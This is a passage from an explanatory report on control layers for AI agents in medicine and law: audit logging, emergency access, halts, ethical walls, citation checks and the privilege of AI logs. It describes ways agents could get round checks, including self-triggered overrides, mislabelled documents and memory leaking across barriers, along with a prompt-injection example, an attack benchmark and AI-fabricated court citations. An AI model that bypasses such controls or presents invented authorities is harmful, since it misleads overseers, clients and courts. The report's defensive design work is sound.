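| Does it give the result? | Yes, success or failure | No |
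| Can it carry a signature? | Not in a field of its own | Yes |

A Provenance resource has to point to a target. When the wrapper blocks the 2,700 mg order, there is no order to point to, so only an AuditEvent records the attempt. A hospital that stored only Provenance resources would have no record of blocked attempts.

FHIR can represent the agent as a device with a version number, but it has no standard field for the version of the agent's prompt or the exact facts that a policy check used. The wrapper has to add these as extensions or keep them in its own log, linked by a shared correlation number. A hospital that wants a hash chain also has to add one.

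### Emergency access

Suppose an unconscious patient arrives and the nearest physician isn't on the list of staff allowed to open the chart. HIPAA requires a procedure for obtaining necessary data in an emergency. The usual design, known as "break the glass", lets the physician override the denial:

1. The screen warns her that access is restricted and asks for a reason.
2. She gives one and signs in again.
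3. The system opens this patient's chart for a limited time.
4. It flags the access and alerts the privacy office, which reviews it afterwards.

A FHIR AuditEvent can record the purpose of an access with a code for emergency treatment or for breaking the glass, so reviewers can find these cases quickly.

An agent must not be able to trigger the override itself. It could write a convincing reason every time, and a later review doesn't restore a patient's privacy. If the physician wants the agent to read the chart too, she should include the agent in her request, and the log should record that separately.

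The override should also apply only to access. A physician with a good reason to exceed an ordinary dose limit can enter the order herself, and a pharmacist will check it. If emergency access also lifted the agent's dose limit, the 2,700 mg order could go through unnoticed in the rush.

Frequent overrides usually mean the access rule is wrong. If night-shift physicians break the glass 50 times a night because the system has no data on who is on duty, reviewers will have trouble finding the one employee who opened a neighbour's chart out of curiosity.

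### A safe halt while care is under way

When a hospital halts its medication agent, the halt should block new proposals but leave signed orders in place, unless a clinician decides that the fault affected them. Cancelling signed orders, as a trading desk cancels untraded orders when it halts its options agent, could stop drugs that patients need.

The wrapper should list unsigned proposals in order of when each dose is due and include the facts behind each one, because a clinician will have to check those facts again. A false trip is harmful because other patients wait while physicians replace the stopped proposals by hand. If it stops 40 proposals at 2 a.m. and each takes six minutes to replace, two physicians on duty would need two hours.

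Read-only mode is a poor choice if the agent has been mixing up charts, because a summary containing another patient's allergies could lead a physician to make the same mistake. Staff should instead stop using the agent altogether and go back to the record system.

If the record system is down too, the hospital uses paper forms and printed medication lists. HIPAA requires a plan for continuing critical operations in an emergency while protecting patient data. For an agent, the return to normal is riskier than the outage. Suppose a nurse gives the child 270 mg at 14:00 and records it on paper, and the agent restarts at 15:00. The electronic chart shows no dose, so the agent proposes another 270 mg and the wrapper allows it. To prevent this, staff must enter each patient's paper doses before the agent resumes work on that patient.

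Utah specifies what happens after a halt in its newer treatment pilots, including Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. Such an event also pauses the AI's independent work, and physicians return to reviewing every case. This keeps patients' treatment going if the company has enough physicians. If a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing a 10% sample takes five hours of physicians' time a day, while reviewing all of them takes 50.

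Without those extra physicians, patients have to wait for renewals during a halt. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and stopping either one early raises the risk of a stroke. The service should therefore put patients whose tablets will run out soonest first, regardless of when they made their requests. Either party can end Doctronic's agreement at any time, and the termination clause doesn't mention renewals in progress.

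### When the software is a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Exclusions include administrative software, such as scheduling and billing systems, and some decision-support software for health professionals. Decision-support software is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

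An agent that drafts orders may be excluded from device regulation if it shows the physician the weight, allergies and guideline behind each dose. The argument for exclusion is weaker if the screen shows only a drug name and an "Approve" button. A system that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy can hardly qualify, because no professional reviews its recommendation first. Nolla's app is even harder to exclude because it scores acne from a scan of the patient's face.

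The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has nevertheless left Utah's renewal pilot alone. In January it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported. Neither position is a formal ruling that such software isn't a device. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thinks the agency could defer to the state or eventually require authorisation. Utah's waivers cover only state rules, so they wouldn't exempt the pilot from a federal requirement.

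In the European Union, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally a medical device of class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. A medication agent in that class would also count as high-risk under the AI Act once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply.

### Tests of clinical safeguards

Few published tests measure the safeguards around a clinical agent rather than its medical answers. Amazon's demonstration confirmed that its gateway allowed two permitted calls and refused two forbidden ones, but it didn't test calls in the hour after 9 p.m., when the rule fails. FORGE's drug-safety experiment used public drug labels, and the clinical triage agent in the TraceAegis tests came from its developers' own benchmark. Of these, only Utah's pilot involves real patients, and its published results measure agreement between physicians and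 the AI, not how often a safeguard caught a dangerous renewal.

None of these tests measured how many wrong orders physicians would sign if some were planted among an agent's proposals. They also didn't measure false trips on a ward, misuse of emergency access, or duplicate doses after a restart. Utah had put off measuring most benefits until the pilot's later phases, so it isn't yet known whether patients do better than with an ordinary refill request.

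A hospital could test some of this with a fictional patient in a copy of its record system. It could submit the 2,700 mg order, the 600 mg order based on a weight in pounds, and an order with the allergy list missing, then restart the agent before a dose recorded on paper has been entered. Physicians and pharmacists should take part without knowing which orders are wrong, because the 600 mg order will pass the wrapper and only a person can stop it.

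## Confidentiality, court filings and logs in legal work

So far the law firm's agent has had a search tool and sometimes an email tool. A legal agent with more tools might also sign contracts, file documents with a court, prepare bills and move clients' money. The table ranks these tools roughly by how hard their effects are to reverse, starting with the hardest.

| Tool | A possible mistake | What the firm can still do | Sensible default |
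|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The settlement memo goes to the opposing lawyer | Ask the lawyer to delete it | Hold messages to outsiders |
| Court filing | A brief cites an invented case | Correct it, though the original may stay on the public record | Hold every filing |
| Contract signature | The client accepts a term it never agreed to | Ask the other side to release the client | Hold every signature |
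| Client-money account | A payment goes to the wrong person | Replace the money, then try to recover it | Require two approvers |
| Document search | The agent reads another client's file | Delete the text, if no person has seen it | Allow within the matter, deny outside it |
| Billing | A bill includes hours nobody worked | Correct the draft or refund the client | Allow drafts, hold final bills |

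Email ranks above client money because a firm can't undo the disclosure of a secret to an opponent, but it can replace lost money from its own funds. Solicitors in England and Wales must replace it immediately.

One tool can have both trivial and binding effects. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of a paralegal who asks an AI legal assistant to mark a matter as "Under Review". The assistant may do this. The paralegal then passes on a request for the assistant to tell outside counsel that the company accepts a cap on indemnities. That message would bind the company, so the assistant should hold it for the general counsel, even though the paralegal is a trusted user.

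### A search that crosses an internal barrier

When two clients' interests conflict, a firm may put an internal barrier, or ethical wall, between the teams that advise them. Suppose one team handles a client's claim against a supplier over a late delivery (matter A), and another advises a bank that has lent the supplier money (matter B). The bank's file contains a report that the supplier will run out of cash by March. The client in matter A would like to know that before settlement talks, but the firm owes the bank a duty not to reveal it. Both files are in the same store, so a search for the supplier's name matches the report.

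The wrapper allows a read only if the session's matter number matches the document's label, and the user and the recipient both belong to that matter's team. In a session for matter A, with Lee on team A and Patel on team B, it decides as follows:

| Proposed action | User | Document label | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's letter | Lee | A | Lee | Allow |
| Open the bank's report | Lee | B | Lee | Deny |
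| Open the bank's report | Patel | B | Patel | Deny; Patel needs a session for matter B |
| Open an unlabelled note | Lee | None | Lee | Deny until someone labels it |
| Email the supplier's letter | Lee | A | An outside expert | Hold |

The wrapper has to remove forbidden documents before the agent receives the search results, because a title alone can disclose a secret. A refusal can disclose one too. A message that access to "Supplier insolvency: the bank's options" is denied would reveal to Lee most of what the barrier is meant to hide. The agent should get the same reply as for a document that doesn't exist, and the real reason should appear only in the log.

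Suppose a secretary saves the bank's report in matter A's folder, and the store labels it A. Every input then passes the check, so the agent reads the report. A further check could hold any document labelled A that mentions the bank, but it would also hold ordinary letters giving the supplier's bank details.

If the agent keeps notes between sessions, correcting the label isn't enough. Suppose the agent writes on Monday that the supplier will probably run out of cash by March, and somebody corrects the label on Tuesday. When Lee asks on Wednesday how quickly to settle, the agent recommends settling before March. The wrapper finds no forbidden read that day because the agent consulted only its own notes.

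The firm should therefore keep a separate memory for each matter, and each note should inherit the labels of everything the agent had read, following the provenance rules described earlier. When a label changes, staff can use the log to find every note and draft that depends on the document and quarantine them. If Lee has already read the advice, software cannot undo that, and the firm may have to take Lee off the matter, inform its clients, or stop acting.

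### Competence, confidentiality and supervision

US lawyers' duties come from state rules, most of which follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how they apply to generative AI:

- Competence: lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. How much of its output they must verify depends on the tool and the task.
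- Confidentiality: a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- Supervision: managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow them.

The opinion also warns that a self-learning tool may reveal one client's information to lawyers behind an ethical wall, even if only one firm uses the tool. The opinion is advisory, not binding, and mostly concerns software that writes text. An agent that also sends the text makes the duty to supervise harder to meet, because a lawyer has to review the work before it goes out.

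In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales ruled on two cases of false citations together, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research, and that heads of firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures to ensure this. The Solicitors Regulation Authority had accepted a simpler safeguard in May 2025, when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that recovers small debts using an AI system that can't propose case law.

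Some courts now include the duty to check citations in their filing rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a Florida rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

### False citations and the price of them

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide involving hallucinated material by 23 November. The quarterly number has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. At that pace the quarter would end near 200, though late additions will probably raise the figure. Charlotin mainly credits better models for the decline and doesn't consider the total large. He notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only court decisions, so it excludes errors that no judge noticed.

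*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people involved represent themselves, but more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers. In the harshest recent example, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York federal judge entered a default judgment in February, so the lawyer's client lost the case. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

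Other sanctions vary widely. An Illinois court fined a firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. A Massachusetts federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). The judge refused in November to reconsider (Muyskens (2026), in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*). The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. His clerk had caught false quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it.

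### Checks before the agent files

Software built to stop data leaks doesn't catch false citations, because nothing sensitive leaves the firm, as *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) points out. A filing tool needs its own sequence of checks:

1. The wrapper extracts every citation and looks it up. The Free Law Project, a non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers software that matches citations against more than 18 million in its database. A citation it can't find may be invented, mistyped or missing from the database, so the wrapper should hold the brief for a lawyer.
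2. It compares the case name, court and year with the record it found. An invented case can carry the volume and page number of a real one.
3. It searches the opinion for each quotation, allowing for marked omissions and changes.
4. It consults a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision.
5. A lawyer reads the cited passage beside the sentence it is supposed to support.
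6. The responsible lawyer approves the finished document. The wrapper stores its hash and files only a document that matches.

Steps 1 to 4 can all succeed even when a real case doesn't support the argument. As a hypothetical example, suppose the brief states that under *Marsh v. Dell*, "a supplier is liable for every late delivery". The case exists, nobody has overturned it, and those words appear in the opinion. But the judge was summarising the losing side's argument and went on to reject it. Only somebody who reads the surrounding paragraphs will notice this. A language model could flag suspicious passages for the lawyer, but three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* missed cases that didn't even exist.

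Such errors are common. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. Checking only that cited cases exist could therefore miss nearly half of the errors. The true share is probably higher, because a judge can spot an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that a brief misstates it.

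Courts also treat invented cases differently from real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York federal court fined a lawyer $2,500 for citing invented cases. The court deliberately did not count real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). It still called those citations "grossly misleading" and said they might merit sanctions.

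Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. These weaknesses involve no false statement, so a lawyer who knows the case has to look for them.

Approval also has to mean that the approver has read the cited cases. In the Illinois case, the drafting partner knew that colleagues would review her work, but lead counsel didn't consider checking cases part of his final review. The wrapper could require a name beside each citation, so that nobody can assume someone else read the case. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a related failure in the *LiveVideo* litigation, where a New York lawyer let others use his court login to file papers that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. If the gateway alone holds the login and releases it only for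 an approved hash, an agent can't file a later draft under the lawyer's name.

### What courts have ruled about AI conversations

A good log helps a lawyer whose filing goes wrong. The court in *Jimenez-Fogarty* ordered the lawyer to describe in detail how she had drafted her briefs. She described her "typical" process of checking every citation by hand, but the court said she obviously hadn't followed it. A lawyer with a log could say where each citation came from and who, if anyone, had read it.

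The same log contains the client's confidential questions and the lawyer's thinking about the case, which would be useful to an opponent. Two US doctrines may protect it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine gives qualified protection to material prepared for litigation.

Neither protected Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a fraud case who used the consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. Investigators seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave these reasons for letting prosecutors read them:

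- Claude isn't a lawyer, so the exchanges weren't communications between lawyer and client.
- They weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties.
- Heppner didn't use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. The judge called this a closer question, because the defence maintained that Heppner had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyer. But the lawyer hadn't told him to, so what mattered was whether he intended to get legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Sharing the results with the lawyer later didn't make them privileged.
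- They weren't work product, because Heppner prepared them on his own initiative and they didn't reflect his lawyer's strategy at the time.

Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it. A firm should therefore warn clients not to paste its advice into a consumer chatbot.

The ruling doesn't decide whether the records of a law firm's own AI agent are protected. The judge wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed Heppner to use it. *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), from the law firm Venable, reads the decision narrowly, as an application of ordinary rules rather than a finding that AI use automatically waives privilege. The decision is also one trial judge's view, and he expressly disagreed with an earlier work-product decision from his own district.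 AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists another case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, as protecting AI-assisted work product. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts that lawyers had written to ChatGPT as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind. Logs of lawyers' own work, under a contract that bars the vendor from training on the data, look much more likely to be protected than Heppner's chats, but that isn't settled.

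The main orders to preserve AI logs come from the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve and segregate output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. On 5 January 2026, the district judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. As Rakoff describes that decision, users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to the platform and that it keeps in the normal course of business. The orders applied to OpenAI and didn't decide whether a law firm's logs are privileged. But they show that a court can make a vendor keep text its customers believe they have deleted, so a firm should find out what its vendor stores.

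### Who reads the log, and when to delete it

A firm that uses its log to defend itself may have to disclose more than it wanted. Under US federal evidence rules, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material can lose protection for other material on the same subject if fairness requires the two to be considered together. The attorney-client privilege also belongs to the client, so the firm can't freely give it up. Storing approvals, times and document hashes separately from prompts and results lets the firm prove that a lawyer approved a brief at 16:10 without handing over her questions about its weak points.

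The barrier has to apply to the log too. If Lee could search every entry, the log would reveal the bank's report, which the document store had blocked. Each entry should carry its matter label, and the wrapper should check log searches the same way it checks document searches. An engineer who tunes the breaker can usually work with counts and matter numbers, as long as the matter's name is hidden.

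A log entry is harder to handle when it records an agent on matter A accidentally reading a document from matter B. Neither team should read the whole entry. The firm can ask someone outside both teams, such as its general counsel or an outside lawyer, to investigate and tell each team only what it needs to know. The log should record what the investigator opened.

Deletion raises a similar conflict. The bank will want its report removed from matter A's systems at once, but if litigation over the leak is likely, destroying every copy could itself be misconduct. Staff can meet both demands by quarantining the report, moving the text out of the agent's reach and keeping one sealed copy for the investigator.

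The firm can delete ordinary entries on a schedule until someone reasonably expects litigation, then place a legal hold on the matter. The hold has to suspend every deletion job, including the destruction of encryption keys, and apply to the vendor as well. In US federal civil cases, if a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, the court can order measures to cure the harm. The harshest penalties, such as default judgment, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

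### Tests of legal agents

The legal AI company Harvey has published a benchmark in which agents draft documents from a client's files. On a private set of 120 tasks, the best model as of 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.08% of tasks (Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026)). Harvey says the public version has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. If the private tasks have a similar number, the best agent misses an average of about two criteria per task. Two language models graded the drafts, so the exact figures depend on their judgement.

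The benchmark's agents have only file tools and no internet access, so they can't email an opponent, file a brief or move money. The benchmark also doesn't test whether they respect a barrier. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) comes closer, with a simulated law firm of 195 case files for testing attacks on agents, including attempts to extract privileged information. But no published study appears to have measured legal agents under the matter barriers, filing checks and breakers described here, so it isn't known how often a barrier stops a real leak or how much legitimate work it blocks. The benchmark's scores suggest that a lawyer will usually have to spend time correcting an agent's draft.

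### A halt hours before a deadline

Suppose a brief with 40 citations is due at midnight, and a circuit breaker halts the agent at 9 p.m. because the agent has opened 600 documents in an hour. The agent may be stuck in a loop, or Lee may have asked it for a last search of the correspondence.

The halt should stop the agent without cutting off the lawyers' access. The wrapper should immediately give them the latest draft and a list of the citations that nobody has read. At five minutes each, one lawyer would need 200 minutes to check all 40, which is too long, but two lawyers would finish in 100 minutes, with 80 to spare. If time runs short, they should cut any citation they haven't verified, along with any argument that depends on it. A replacement suggested by a model would also need checking.

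The reason for the halt determines which draft the lawyers can use. If the agent was only looping, the latest draft may be fine. If it had read the bank's report, every draft after that is suspect, and the lawyers have to return to the last version that doesn't depend on the report. Someone outside the team has to identify that version.

A circuit breaker shouldn't become more lenient as a midnight filing deadline approaches, and the firm needs a partner from outside the team on call to decide whether to reset it. Receiving a brief late doesn't excuse a lawyer from responsibility for it. In November a Delaware judge found that three lawyers, including a local lawyer who said he had received the brief at the last minute, had broken professional rules over its false authorities. The judge fined only the other two (Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

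A US federal court can extend most deadlines for good cause if the lawyer asks before time runs out, so Lee should prepare that request at 9 p.m. rather than at 11:55. Courts have much less freedom to extend the time for starting a claim or an appeal. But a notice of appeal needs no case citations and a complaint usually needs few, so a lawyer can prepare and file either by hand while the agent is halted. For long briefs, the firm can avoid much of the problem by barring the agent from changing the text after, say, 6 p.m. on the last day, so that people have the evening to read the brief.
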